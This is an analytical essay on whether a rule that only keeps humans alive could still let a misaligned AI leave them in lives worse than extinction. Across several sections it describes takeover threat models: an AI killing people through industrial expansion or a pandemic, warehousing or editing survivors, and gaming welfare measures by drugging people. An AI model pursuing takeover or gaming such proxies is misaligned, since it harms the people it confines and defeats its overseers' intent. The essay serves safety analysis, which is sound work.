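# Survival guarantees for humanity without a floor against suffering

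## What a survival guarantee promises and what it leaves out

AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that pursue what their makers intend. Most proposals aim to achieve this fully, or at least to build a system that accepts correction when it goes wrong. A few aim only to give a powerful system one small value in case the larger effort fails. One suggested value is keeping humans alive, or leaving them alone.

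A *survival guarantee* requires a system to keep humans alive but sets no terms for how they live. A *non-interference target* requires a system to leave humans, or their options and surroundings, unaffected by its actions. Neither includes a minimum standard of life. An *anti-suffering floor* adds a minimum that no human may live below. The discussion below examines whether an outcome worse than human extinction could satisfy either target without a floor, and whether adding a floor is an easy fix or brings back the full difficulty of defining human welfare.

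### Why anyone would aim so low

The case for a minimal value starts from the danger of indifference. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that a powerful AI with no feelings about humanity either way would destroy it, along with all other sentient life from Earth. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from an organisation that works on AI safety, describes the likely mechanism. Machines that hold all the power expand their industry, and in doing so they boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for material, and people die as a by-product. Sparing them would slow the expansion only slightly, so an extremely small motive to keep humans alive might prevent these deaths. (It would do much less for people who die in the takeover itself, or against a system that actively wants them dead.)

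*Project Ideas* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, treats an AI's concern for humans as a backup plan. If nobody manages to align powerful AI systems or stop their construction, some misaligned systems are still preferable to others. One preferable kind would care enough about humans to give them "a small utopia" while keeping most of the universe for its own ends.

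The fallback plan rests partly on a guess that some good properties are easier to train than corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Corrigibility may be an unnatural property that training rarely produces, but a lack of spite, or some wish that humans do well by their own standards, might emerge often under some ways of training. Anything as intricate as human values would require a highly targeted search. The fallback could therefore work even if the main plan failed. Forethought concedes that it also might not, because developers can't easily rehearse losing control, and behaviour they train in ordinary situations may not carry over to that one.

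A small utopia is much more than survival. Asking for survival alone is attractive because it looks like something one can write down as a rule that the number of people must not fall.

Counting survivors also requires a definition of who is alive. If an AI rewired every brain on Earth so that everyone approved of it, a census would find nobody missing. Redwood Research counts this as death. It also counts uploading (scanning a brain and running it as software) as death if the person would reject it on reflection, but not if they would accept it. Someone else could count anyone with a beating heart as alive. A system that follows only the letter of its target would have no reason to prefer the stricter definition.

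A result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more formal reason to distrust short goals. Unless a goal is specified with an astronomical amount of information, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises its expected reward under that goal brings about catastrophe. Such an agent would do better to ignore the goal and follow a policy chosen without it. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a briefly specified goal can help. The theorem is about an agent that maximises the short goal, whereas a survival guarantee limits a system that mostly pursues something else, so the result applies to survival guarantees only as a warning.

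### Extinction, bad continued existence and s-risk

A survival guarantee is meant to prevent extinction, which is only one of the things people fear from a powerful AI. Redwood Research defines extinction strictly: an AI takeover causes the death of every human in the universe within 300 years. The definition excludes cases where people make a properly informed decision to end the species.

In *bad continued existence*, humans survive, but in lives that they or a fair judge would rate very poor or worse than death. A survival guarantee does not rule this out. People who agree on every fact about such lives may still disagree about whether the outcome is *worse than extinction*, meaning worse than the painless end of humanity, because that depends on their view of value.

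An *s-risk* is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, uses an earlier definition that refers to suffering in "cosmically significant amounts". The sufferers need not be human. They might be wild animals that a civilisation spreads to other planets without considering their welfare, or digital minds, if such minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute. DiGiovanni regards s-risks as larger in scale than factory farming, which by 2020 killed about 70 billion land animals a year and plausibly accounts for a large share of all suffering in history.

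An s-risk can occur whether or not humanity survives, and bad continued existence is not always an s-risk. An AI could keep eight billion people comfortable while running its industry on trillions of suffering digital workers. That would be an s-risk, even though it would satisfy both the survival guarantee and a floor against suffering that covers only humans. If the AI killed everyone and ran the same industry, the result would be both extinction and an s-risk. Keeping eight billion people in locked rooms would be a horrific case of bad continued existence, but farms kill about that many animals every six weeks. It would reach the scale of an s-risk only if it lasted for ages or if the system multiplied the number of prisoners.

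DiGiovanni argues that aligning AI with human intent is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks, and that avoiding the worst cases may be easier than fully solving alignment. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a floor against suffering. But his claim is about astronomical suffering, and guaranteeing each living person a decent minimum is more demanding.

### The target in symbols

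Let x stand for a course of action open to the system. Write c(x) for its cost, in resources that the system would rather spend on its own ends; N(x) for the number of living humans that results; and wᵢ(x) for the welfare of person i, on a scale where zero marks a life neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. A system that has a survival guarantee, and no other interest in people, solves this problem:

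minimise c(x), subject to N(x) ≥ N₀

Here N₀ is the number of people who must stay alive. The formula does not include the welfare terms wᵢ. Every course of action still produces some level of welfare, but only as a by-product, and w ends up at whatever level takes the fewest resources. That level could be tolerable. Calm, healthy people may take fewer resources to keep alive than wretched ones, in which case the least demanding option is also a fairly kind one. But people could equally be stored as if in a warehouse. The formula favours neither outcome, so any confidence about which will result has to come from facts about the resources each requires, or from the system's other objectives.

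A non-interference target compares people's situation under x with a baseline in which the system does nothing, and requires the difference to stay small. It sets no separate standard for welfare, so people fare about as well as they would have if the system had done nothing, even if that means starving.

The floor adds a condition to the survival guarantee:

wᵢ(x) ≥ w_min, for every person i

A floor on average welfare would not protect every person. If the floor were +1, one billion people could live at −5 as long as the other seven billion lived at +2, because the average would be +1.125.

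*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes a similar structure. In its model, resources are limited, people care about L attributes, and an agent's reward covers only J of them. The paper finds conditions under which omitting any attribute makes the people arbitrarily worse off. Intuitively, the agent has no reason to leave resources in an attribute that adds nothing to its reward. A survival guarantee covers N and omits w, so J is 1 and L is 2. The model fits only loosely, since its agent pushes the rewarded attributes as high as it can, whereas N only has to meet a threshold, and w loses resources to the system's other goals. The paper also shows that weaker assumptions can lead to models with good average and worst cases.

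A floor puts w back in, but only crudely, and it is disputed whether that is enough. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies (stand-in goals) that leave attributes out. A proxy can be simpler than human values and still respond to all of them, and an anti-suffering floor seems to be an attempt at such a proxy. But Cross and colleagues find a condition under which some proxies that depend on every attribute are still catastrophic, so including w does not by itself prevent catastrophe.

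### An invented example with three prices

Suppose the population and N₀ are both eight billion. The system can let everyone die at no cost, or keep them all alive in one of three ways. Option A costs 1 unit and gives each person a welfare of −5, option B costs 10 and gives +1, and option C costs 100 and gives +8. All the figures are invented.

| Target | Option selected | Cost | Welfare per person |
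|---|---|---|---|
| No target concerning humans | Everyone dies | 0 | none |
| Survival guarantee | A | 1 | −5 |
| Survival guarantee with a floor at 0 | B | 10 | +1 |
| Survival guarantee with a floor at +2 | C | 100 | +8 |
| Highest welfare, at any cost | C | 100 | +8 |

The floor at zero takes 9 more units, which is nine times what bare survival takes but only nine billionths of the resources of a system that commands a billion units. Redwood Research's guesses at the real fraction needed to keep people alive are about this size or smaller. Much of the disagreement over floors is about which of these two comparisons determines what a system would do. The 9 units would be negligible to a system that gives human welfare even slight weight, but a system that gives it no weight has no reason to use them this way.

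Within certain ranges, the exact height of the floor doesn't change which option is selected. A floor above −5 and no higher than +1 selects B. A floor above +1 and no higher than +8 selects C, which requires 99 units more than bare survival. No option passes a floor above +8, and the target does not cover that case.

A non-interference target doesn't fit into the table, because it depends on how people would have lived without the system. If they would have lived at +1, B comes closest to that baseline. If they would have lived at −5, A matches it exactly, at least on welfare.

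In the top row of the table, the system has no target, spends nothing, and everyone dies. In the second row, it has the survival guarantee, spends one unit, and eight billion people live at −5. If a life at −5 is worse than none, and survival never leads to anything better, the guarantee produces a worse result than having no target. Someone who thinks that survival leaves a chance of rescue, or that a human future has value apart from the welfare of those who live in it, could accept every number in the table and still prefer the second row.

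The example's ranking of options by the resources they need is also invented, but it is plausible. Redwood Research ranks the real options similarly. Keeping people only as uploads takes the fewest resources, keeping their bodies alive takes more, and preserving the Earth takes more still. A system with only a very weak motive to keep people alive might therefore destroy the biosphere and house them in a shelter. The ranking doesn't include welfare. Life in a shelter might score −5 or +1, and the target doesn't determine which.

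### What happens if the system misreads welfare

So far the system has measured w correctly. Suppose instead that it measures welfare by asking people how satisfied they are, and that under option A it drugs everyone. They report +3, while a fair judge would still put their lives at −5. Option A now passes a floor of zero for one unit, so the system selects it, and the outcome is the same as it would be without the floor.

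The opposite mistake does less harm in this example. If the system rates B at −1, it moves up to C, overspends by 90 units, and people live at +8. Errors that make a cheap, bad option look acceptable are more worrying, because a system that minimises cost will choose exactly those options. Even if it judges all but one of a million options correctly, it will choose the one it misjudges if that option is a miserable life that passes the test and costs the least.

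*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a policy which maximises a measure M may not maximise a target V, even if the two correlate well across some reference set of cases. Whether a proxy becomes harmful under pressure depends on the measure, the choices available and the setting. Reported satisfaction may be a decent guide among people who haven't been drugged, who are also the people on whom researchers can check it.

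Cross and colleagues show that even a small error in an agent's values can be catastrophic. In one of their models, researchers accept an agent if its values differ from human values on no more than a set share of possible states of the world. Their example is a railway junction with two switches, which gives four possible states. The agent agrees with people about three of them but gives its highest score to the fourth, in which both trains turn and crash. Whenever people regard no state as perfect and don't value all states alike, an agent can have catastrophic values while misjudging only one state. Cross and colleagues prove that such an agent could pass the test, but they don't estimate how often one would.

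The test can be looser if people regard many states as perfect, since a catastrophic agent then has to misjudge all of them. A floor treats everything above the bar as equally acceptable, so it seems to benefit from this, but the benefit depends on a strict definition of "catastrophic". Cross and colleagues call an agent's values catastrophic only if every way of optimising them ends badly, and they note that other values can still lead to poor outcomes under some ways of optimising. Taking the option that passes with the least effort is one such way, and it would lead to the drugged population of option A.

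### Three views

One view is that a system that uses any resources to keep people alive will probably treat them tolerably, because decent treatment takes so few additional resources. Forethought expects that an AI would need few resources even to stop humans from competing with it, and could do so without much harm to their happiness.

A guarantee of bare survival permits confinement, experimentation and degraded lives. Yudkowsky and Soares support this point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They list ways of "caring a little" that people would hate, though they expect that events will never get that far.

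The remaining view is that partly humane values are more dangerous than none, because a small error may be enough to make a system built around what people value and fear produce what they fear. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* therefore recommends designs that differ greatly from any system that would bring about fates worse than death.

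## The view that a system which keeps people alive will treat them tolerably

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that a powerful AI might spare people out of slight kindness. He was disputing the confidence with which Soares and Yudkowsky predict that an AI which takes power will kill everyone, not defending survival guarantees or discussing floors. But if his argument works, it makes a separate floor look unnecessary. The motive he expects to keep people alive is concern for what they want, and a system with that motive would not want to just keep them in storage.

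### A little kindness

Christiano starts from how humans treat creatures that have no power over them. People care a little about whether actual cows get what they want, which is different from liking how a field with cows in it looks. They kill cows to get something else they want, but wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily trivial gain. He measures this narrow kind of kindness by the share of its resources that an agent would spend helping weak agents get what they want, and he puts humanity's share at well over a millionth. Soares calls the disposition *pseudokindness*, because "kindness" implies too much else, and he objects that most of the many ways to "satisfy" someone's preferences end badly.

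Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has been able to examine, and they have this trait. Someone who is sure that an AI would use people for their atoms has to be sure that its share is below about a trillionth, a millionth of the human figure. Christiano sees no good reason for such confidence. A mind produced by a messy process has many separate preferences, any of which could include some kindness. Selection hardly acts on amounts this small, since an agent loses almost nothing by having them.

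Yudkowsky has answered that human kindness depended on a series of accidents, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano thinks the number of these accidents supports his own view, because if many unrelated things can each make a species kinder, something may well do the same for AI systems. They learn by imitating people, who are often kind, and developers reward them for seeming kind. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* relies on a similar hope that training on human data might leave an AI about as unwilling to let humanity die out as humans would be to let an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out.

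Christiano finds one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped human feelings while humans were still fairly unintelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, and this continued training could remove any kindness it began with. He replies that this would happen only if kindness were a handicap in the training tasks, but accepts that long enough training on such tasks would remove it.

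In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says he can see the chance of an AI being slightly kind falling to 50% but not to 10%. A reader who commented on Redwood Research's notes puts the chance that an AI would have any reason to keep people alive at 10–15% at most, and most of that comes from possible dealings with aliens. Neither estimate is based on an experiment.

The cows are also an awkward example. Humans may devote more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker creatures, but they also run factory farms. Slightly kind creatures can still treat weaker ones terribly when the weaker ones are useful. Christiano's argument therefore works best if humans are of no use to the AI, so that nothing weighs against the kindness. That seems a fair assumption about human labour, but it is less safe if an AI has reasons to study people or to trade them.

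### What it costs to spare people

A little kindness is enough to keep people alive only if the AI gives up very little by sparing them. Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humanity. The main disadvantage of sparing people is delay, and he expects that keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI's industrial expansion by closer to a month than a year. A month matters to an AI that aims to spread across the universe, because as the universe expands, more distant galaxies become impossible to reach.

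He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Human societies would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small online survey from December 2025, gives an estimate at the low end of the same range, about a month's delay, or one part in a trillion. Leaving the Earth its sunlight afterwards would mean giving up very little energy compared with the energy of all the galaxies the AI could settle.

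An AI might also kill people because they could build a rival AI. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* replies that guarding people would also take few resources. Even several superintelligent guards for each person would add little to the resources needed to feed that person, and the same machines could look after people's homes. Some people would not find life under permanent guard tolerable, but it would remove a motive for killing them.

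All these estimates assume a patient AI. Suppose instead that it discounts the future at a rate r per year, so that a benefit counts for less the later it comes. Pushing all its plans back by a month then costs it a fraction of their total value of about

r / 12

At a discount rate of 1% a year, which would be low for a human business, a month's delay loses about one part in 1,200 of the value, more than 800,000 times a billionth. The loss falls below one part in a billion only if the rate is under about 0.0000012% a year, so the small numbers hold only for a system that barely discounts the future.

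Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on takeover deaths, says impatience could override an AI's small motive to spare people. He adds that an impatient AI would usually have less to gain from a takeover and would be more willing to accept a deal with humans. Rivalry could also override the motive. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover is a conflict among AI systems. AI systems as a whole would gain almost nothing by moving a few days faster, but one faction might gain a much larger share of everything, and it would then give up a lot by slowing down to spare people.

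### Whether caring a little means spending a little

One critic of Greenblatt's notes doubts that an AI that cares slightly about people would devote a small share of its resources to them. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending a hundredth of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, preserving Earth might mean giving up only a billionth of the reachable universe, but that could still be an entire galaxy, and an AI that prefers any other use of that galaxy will choose it over preserving Earth.

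Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, a willingness to give up a tiny fraction of what one has when facing an actual decision, however much that fraction could achieve. He thinks humans often behave like this, and that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy. He grants that a system which cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep anyone alive.

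The idea that survival and decent treatment go together is compatible with either side of this dispute about AI psychology. A system that behaves like the shopper lets people die, so there are no survivors to mistreat. A system of the sort Greenblatt describes makes small sacrifices to give people what they want, and treating them decently is another small sacrifice.

An AI may even give up less by treating people tolerably than by keeping them alive. Greenblatt estimates that nearly all of the AI's loss from keeping people physically alive comes from the delay at the start, while it builds shelters and brings everyone in, which he guesses would take under a month. Giving humanity an entire star a few decades later would be a tiny loss by comparison for a patient AI. These estimates reverse the invented example with three prices, in which a floor at zero took nine times as much as bare survival.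 If he is right, an AI that had already accepted the delay would save relatively little by economising on the care of the people in the shelters.

The best argument for doing without a floor seems to be that treating people tolerably would take few resources. This argument works for any system that gives the quality of human life some positive weight, however small, but not for a system that gives it no weight.

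### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths

Greenblatt has tried to quantify these considerations. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the figures are one researcher's rough guesses. They are conditional on a takeover, which he defines as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power by means other than honest trade with humans.

He begins with deaths from industrial expansion. He gives about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares about them or because it expects someone else to reward it for sparing them. If it has that motive, he puts the chance that it is too weak to matter, because of impatience, rivalry or neglect, at about 20%. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He then raises the odds of survival a little to account for a 30% chance of a much larger motive, worth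 over a thousandth of the AI's resources, and some chance that the AI doesn't want rapid expansion. He ends up with a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

He discusses the other causes more briefly. An AI might actively want people dead, or want to alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing them. It might also kill large numbers of people to make a takeover more likely to succeed, for example by releasing a pandemic. Failed attempts by weaker systems could also be deadly. The expected deaths in the table are an average over all these possibilities, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is.

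| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | about 30% of people in expectation |
| An AI that wants people dead or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | about 25% of people in expectation |
| All causes together | about 25% | about 50% of people in expectation |

The bottom row is the sum of the extinction risks, about 25%, and the expected share of people who die in the remaining 75% of cases. If around 35% of people die in those cases, that adds about another 26%, for a total near one half.

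His guesses have changed. In an earlier comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he put the chance that an AI kills more than 99% of people at 50%, and the chance of literal extinction at a third. He later edited the comment to say that 20% was more accurate for more than 99% dying, and 40% for more than half. Christiano similarly gives a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans die because of one. He advises readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure.

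A 2026 estimate is less useful here because it covers only extinction, not how any survivors would live. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. His estimate isn't conditional on a takeover. On Greenblatt's ratio, three takeovers leave survivors for every one that kills everyone. If takeover were the only route to extinction, a 10% risk of extinction would therefore go with a 30% risk of a takeover that people live through. Neither man has combined the figures this way, and the result is only as good as the guesses behind it, but it suggests that the treatment of survivors is a large part of the problem.

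### What the cheapest survival buys

How well people live may depend on the strength of the AI's motive for keeping them alive. Greenblatt guesses that uploading people would take something like a trillionth of an AI's resources, and perhaps less. Sheltering them would take more, and leaving the Earth intact would take the most, though he puts even that below a billionth. In answer to readers, he guessed that sparing the Earth would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably by less than one. An AI with the weakest motive might therefore only upload people, and one with a slightly stronger motive might only shelter them.

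When Soares raised the possibility that an AI might store people's brains and run them later, Christiano replied that the distinction between this and ordinary survival matters at a trillionth of kindness. At a billionth, he doesn't think people have to die at all. So the claim that a trillionth would already give existing people good lives depends partly on whether they would accept life as software. Some would be delighted, but others, including many religious people, might find the prospect worse than an ordinary death. Soares concedes that a trillionth, directed at people's preferences in precisely the right way, gives a decent chance of an enjoyable future.

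Greenblatt expects that most systems with any concern for people would respect a refusal to be uploaded, because keeping someone in a body takes so few extra resources. A shelter needn't be miserable either, especially if people get a star later. But he also points out that people and organisations almost never handle priorities well when they are tiny, cheap and unlike the rest of their work. He gives this as a reason an AI might never get round to saving anyone. It applies at least as well to how people live afterwards, since a decent life in a shelter would take continuing attention to many small things.

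There could also be few survivors. *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked people which outcomes they would count as doom. The options included an AI that keeps about a thousand humans in a space station forever, a thousand people in a bunker who later repopulate the Earth, and a frozen humanity that thaws once the planet has cooled. Any of these could satisfy a guarantee that the species survives, if the guarantee didn't specify how many people must survive. One commenter objects that such outcomes aren't stable, because people who are powerless, worthless and in the way end up dead. If that is right, it strengthens the case against a floor, because humans would survive only under an AI that truly valued them, and such an AI would presumably treat them well. However, the commenter offers little argument that these outcomes are unstable.

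The AI's reason for keeping people alive also matters. Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI is slightly kind, in the sense needed to want people alive, at a little over 50%, and the chance that it has a motive of any sort to keep them alive at 85%. That leaves around 30 percentage points for cases where people survive only because the AI expects to gain by it. It might sell them to aliens or engage in *acausal trade*, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate because each predicts what the other would do. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues that even a misaligned AI could have reasons of this kind to preserve humanity, if it takes seriously the possibility of future observers such as aliens, their AIs or the operators of a simulation.

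People kept alive because a buyer or observer rewards it will live in whatever way that buyer or observer rewards, which could be very well. One of Greenblatt's readers made the sensible point that anyone who pays extra for living humans, when frozen ones are available, probably cares how well they live. That would be true of a sympathetic buyer, but a collector might care only that they are healthy.

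Another possible motive comes closest to a survival guarantee. The reader who gave 10–15% illustrated it with made-up scores. Suppose an AI loses 1 point for each human it kills, gains 10 points if humans get a star to use as they like, and gains 1,000 points if it uses that star itself. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, so it delays its expansion and spares them. Giving them a star would leave it 990 points worse off than using the star itself, so it gives them none. The reader supposes that they would be "plausibly happy" on what they need to stay alive, but the scores don't include happiness.

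The idea that a survival guarantee needs no floor against suffering has a serious problem. Christiano argues that a system that cares what people want will keep them alive and, for the same reason, treat them decently. But a system can keep people alive for other reasons. A developer who trains a system never to let the number of humans fall has given it an aversion to human deaths, and that system will keep people alive whether or not it is also kind. Their survival is therefore no evidence of how it will treat them.

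### "Alive" and "alive and well"

Greenblatt's 50% survival figure is only an upper limit on the share of people who would have tolerable lives after a takeover. His wide definition of death covers rewired brains and unwanted uploads, as well as any change made without informed consent that a person would consider as bad as death or worse, so some of the people he counts as dead are conscious and suffering. He adds that people who count as alive could also meet fates as bad as death or worse, but he doesn't estimate how many would.

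Another researcher, comparing figures with Christiano, came closer to estimating how often survivors would be treated tolerably. In about half of the takeovers he imagines, many humans go on to live fairly reasonable lives. He gave no breakdown, and he assigned a one-in-three chance to events that fit none of his categories.

In his discussion with Soares, Christiano wrote at length about kindness and put the risk of death at around 50%. A commenter worried that readers would naturally misread this to mean that the other 50% consisted of small utopias in which people live long and happy lives. Some might then prefer the gamble to a long halt in AI development, during which they would probably die of old age.

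Christiano answered that he had mentioned the loss of control over the future in the same sentence as the risk of death. He thinks that losing control with a 50% chance of dying is about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance, and that the difference is too small to affect what anyone should do. He doesn't believe that misaligned AI accounts for most of the risk of outcomes much worse than death, and he isn't sure that misalignment raises that risk. Spite was useful to human ancestors, but he can't see how it would help an AI in training. The commenter thought spite might arise if developers trained many AIs against one another to make them more competitive, or if they tried to instil a sense of justice and produced a taste for punishment.

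That exchange clarified the link between survival and kindness, though it settled little about spite. Another participant remarked that the probability of most humans surviving is only loosely related to the probability that an AI is slightly kind. An AI could be slightly kind but have stronger preferences that get people killed, or it could keep them alive as part of a bargain. Christiano agreed and added that, as far as the two can be told apart, he expects reasoning about cooperation and trade to be a bigger cause of kind behavior in an AI than kindness for its own sake.

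## The view that bare survival permits confinement, experimentation and degraded lives

If a system keeps people alive only because a rule requires it, how they live depends on what the rule permits and on the goals of the system or whoever commands it.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, start from the common belief that some fates are worse than death, such as prolonged torture with no chance of rescue. They think a whole civilisation could meet an equivalent fate, which they call a "global hellscape".

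Sotala and Gloor also offer a crude way to compare bad outcomes with extinction. They score a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1 and never existing as 0. An outcome with three billion happy people and five billion unhappy ones scores −2 billion, worse than having no people at all. They call this a net suffering outcome. Under many value systems, one could be tolerable for a while if happy lives would outnumber unhappy ones in the end. But the balance might also stay negative over all the lives that people will ever live, which could happen if a system permanently controlled everyone's living conditions.

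There are at least five ways in which survival could lead to lives like these, and some of them need no ill will.

### Storing people at the lowest cost

Under a survival guarantee, a person in a vault counts for as much as a person in a city. A system with other uses for its resources will spend as few as possible on keeping people alive. Armstrong (2014), in *Smarter than us*, a book about whether people can program superhuman machines with suitable goals, gives the example of people entombed on drips. A system could do this without any cruel motive, because the drip supplies what the body needs, the tomb protects it, and anything more would use resources without increasing the number of survivors.

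This assumes that storing people takes fewer resources than housing them, which seems right. People who are awake need room and things to do, and somebody has to stop them from hurting one another. But by the same reasoning, keeping people in comas may take the fewest resources. If the system's definition of "alive" covers people who never wake up, nobody in storage suffers, and the outcome is about as bad as a painless death that someone might one day reverse. The danger of misery arises if the guarantee requires only that people be awake. Adding the word "conscious" to the rule to prevent comas could therefore make the result much worse.

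Even people who are awake in storage might not be miserable, since people often adapt to bad conditions. Sotala and Gloor collect evidence on both sides. They were writing about civilisations that drift under competitive pressure, but the evidence also applies to a vault. One reason for pessimism is the Anna Karenina principle, that many things have to go right for a good result and one failure can spoil it. Conditions that nobody chose for the sake of the people in them will therefore probably be bad. Bad events also affect people more than good ones do. On average, people never fully recover from disability, widowhood or divorce, whereas the benefit of a marriage or a new job fades almost completely.

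Researchers who interviewed people in the slums of Calcutta found them more satisfied with their lives than one might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters still took joy in her surviving son and was glad of her marriage and daily prayers. This offers little reassurance about life in a vault, which would take away most of what she valued. Sotala and Gloor add that the study mainly measured life satisfaction, which is different from how people feel. Feelings depend more on autonomy, respect and having others to count on, and people in a vault would have little of these.

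### Safety with no way out

A designer who worries that a system will provide only the bare minimum might tell it to make survival as likely as possible, whatever else is lost. People might then live in comfort, since comfort helps keep them healthy. But the system would forbid anything that could kill them, including mountaineering and unsupervised travel. It would also prevent suicide and refuse requests for help in dying, because it would count each voluntary death as a failure.

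Even a less extreme version is very strict. Suppose the system must keep each person alive for the next thousand years with a probability of 99.9%. The risk of death that it can allow per year is

h = −ln(0.999) / 1000 ≈ 0.000001

That is one chance in a million a year, from all causes together. A system that maximises the chance of survival has no such allowance and will remove any risk it can.

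Jack Williamson explored this idea in his story "With Folded Hands", published in Astounding Science Fiction in 1947. Humanoid robots whose motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm" arrive in a small town as a commercial product, offered with a free trial and no down payment. One of them tells the main character, who sells an older kind of robot, that they have already eliminated human unhappiness on many other planets, and that it is time to discuss the liquidation of his business. According to a notice of a later edition, Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, the robots enforce their directive gently and impartially, and forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new.

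The humanoids promise obedience as well as protection, but they can't always provide both. They are neither stingy nor cruel, so the lives they allow might meet a floor based only on pain or poor health. People disagree about how bad such lives are. Someone who values freedom above almost everything could rate them below death, while someone else could think a dull but very safe life is well worth living.

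This mechanism requires a system that keeps reducing risk and never decides that people are safe enough. Such a system would confine or coerce some people under any version of the guarantee, but which people depends on whom the guarantee protects. If no particular person may die, the system has to watch everybody. If only the total population must not fall, a birth can make up for a death, so the system can let people climb mountains or end their lives, but it would have a reason to stop them from choosing not to have children. If the guarantee covers only the species, the system could leave most people free and lock a reserve population somewhere safe.

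### Using people as a source of information

A survival guarantee gives a system no reason to study people, but its other goals might. Sotala and Gloor describe a possibility that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called mind crime in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI could simulate human beings in such detail that the simulated people were conscious, put them in various situations to learn about human psychology and society, and then destroy them. It might also simulate the history of life on Earth, including the suffering of wild animals, to estimate whether it is likely to meet other intelligent civilisations.

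A survival guarantee protects simulated people only if they count as human. If they don't, the system can create and delete them as it likes. If they do, and the rule forbids any death, the system must keep running them after the experiment ends, in whatever condition the experiment left them. If the rule instead requires only a total number of people, the system could meet it with simulations and let the people with bodies die. For people with bodies, the guarantee rules out only fatal experiments.

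The mechanism works only if the system wants information that it can't get more easily another way, which is far from obvious. A very capable AI could learn a lot about people from the records they have already left, and once it had its answers it would have no further use for the subjects. Simulations are also easier to repeat than experiments on living people, so people already alive might be in less danger than simulated ones. Nobody knows what a simulation would need to be conscious, which Sotala and Gloor call a central and unresolved problem. If only minds with a particular kind of self-model can suffer, the system might get everything it wants from simulations that feel nothing.

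On the other hand, an AI with an easy goal has more resources to spare for research. Gloor made this point in an earlier essay, from 2016, using the example of an AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip. Similarly, once an AI whose main goal is human survival has put everyone in a safe place, the best use of its remaining resources may be to find out what could still go wrong, which gives it a reason to study how people sicken, panic and fight. Extreme caution and spare capacity could therefore lead it to run experiments even if it has no other interests.

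### Preserving people in an altered form

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI that wanted many things, including to preserve humans, would leave them as they are. People who want to conserve nature would still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children if they could, and might at least anaesthetise animals that insect larvae eat alive. Their wish to preserve nature is sincere, but their other wishes affect what they would preserve. An AI would probably want to make its own changes to humanity, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the results would be pleasant.

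Here the system needs a preference about what people are like and a definition of "human" loose enough to include the edited version. Redwood Research would count a drastic enough change as a death, but under a rule about numbers it need not count as one. The system could also edit people solely to save resources, because smaller and more placid people would need less care. Such edits might even remove distress, and the objection would be that the resulting people, however content, were no longer the ones the guarantee was meant to protect.

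Yudkowsky and Soares then list ways an AI might care slightly about "free people getting what they want". Most of these would satisfy a survival guarantee.

| What the AI does | What happens to people | Is a survival guarantee met? |
|---|---|---|
| Grants any wish within a small budget, with no safeguards | Someone soon wishes for humanity's destruction | No |
| Separates people from one another, then grants their wishes | All but the most cautious ruin their minds or lives | Yes |
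| Satisfies every apparent preference, including spite and vengeance | Pain and cruelty fill their small world | Yes, if the cruelty isn't fatal |
| Governs by the values of the 2020s | People chafe under them for tens of thousands of years | Yes |
| Steers human development towards its own tastes | Humanity becomes something twisted | Yes, if the result still counts as human |
| Treats all life forms as nearly equal "people" | Nematodes, the most numerous animals, get a paradise | Only if humans keep a place in it |
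| Digitises everyone's brains and leaves them alone | The first to master the simulated environment rule it for good | Yes, if uploads count as alive |

They offer these as examples, not predictions, and think any real case would be much stranger. The list therefore shows that slight concern can go wrong in many ways, but not how often it would. Listing seven bad versions and one good one doesn't make the good one improbable, since developers might deliberately train for it.

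Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Christiano about what a small amount of kindness consists of. He imagines an AI that has roughly the right concern for people but gives it little weight, whereas they think an AI is more likely to acquire fragments of human values. If they are right, more resources wouldn't help, because an AI with the wrong idea of what people want could devote a galaxy to them and still make them miserable.

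### Leaving survivors in the hands of other people

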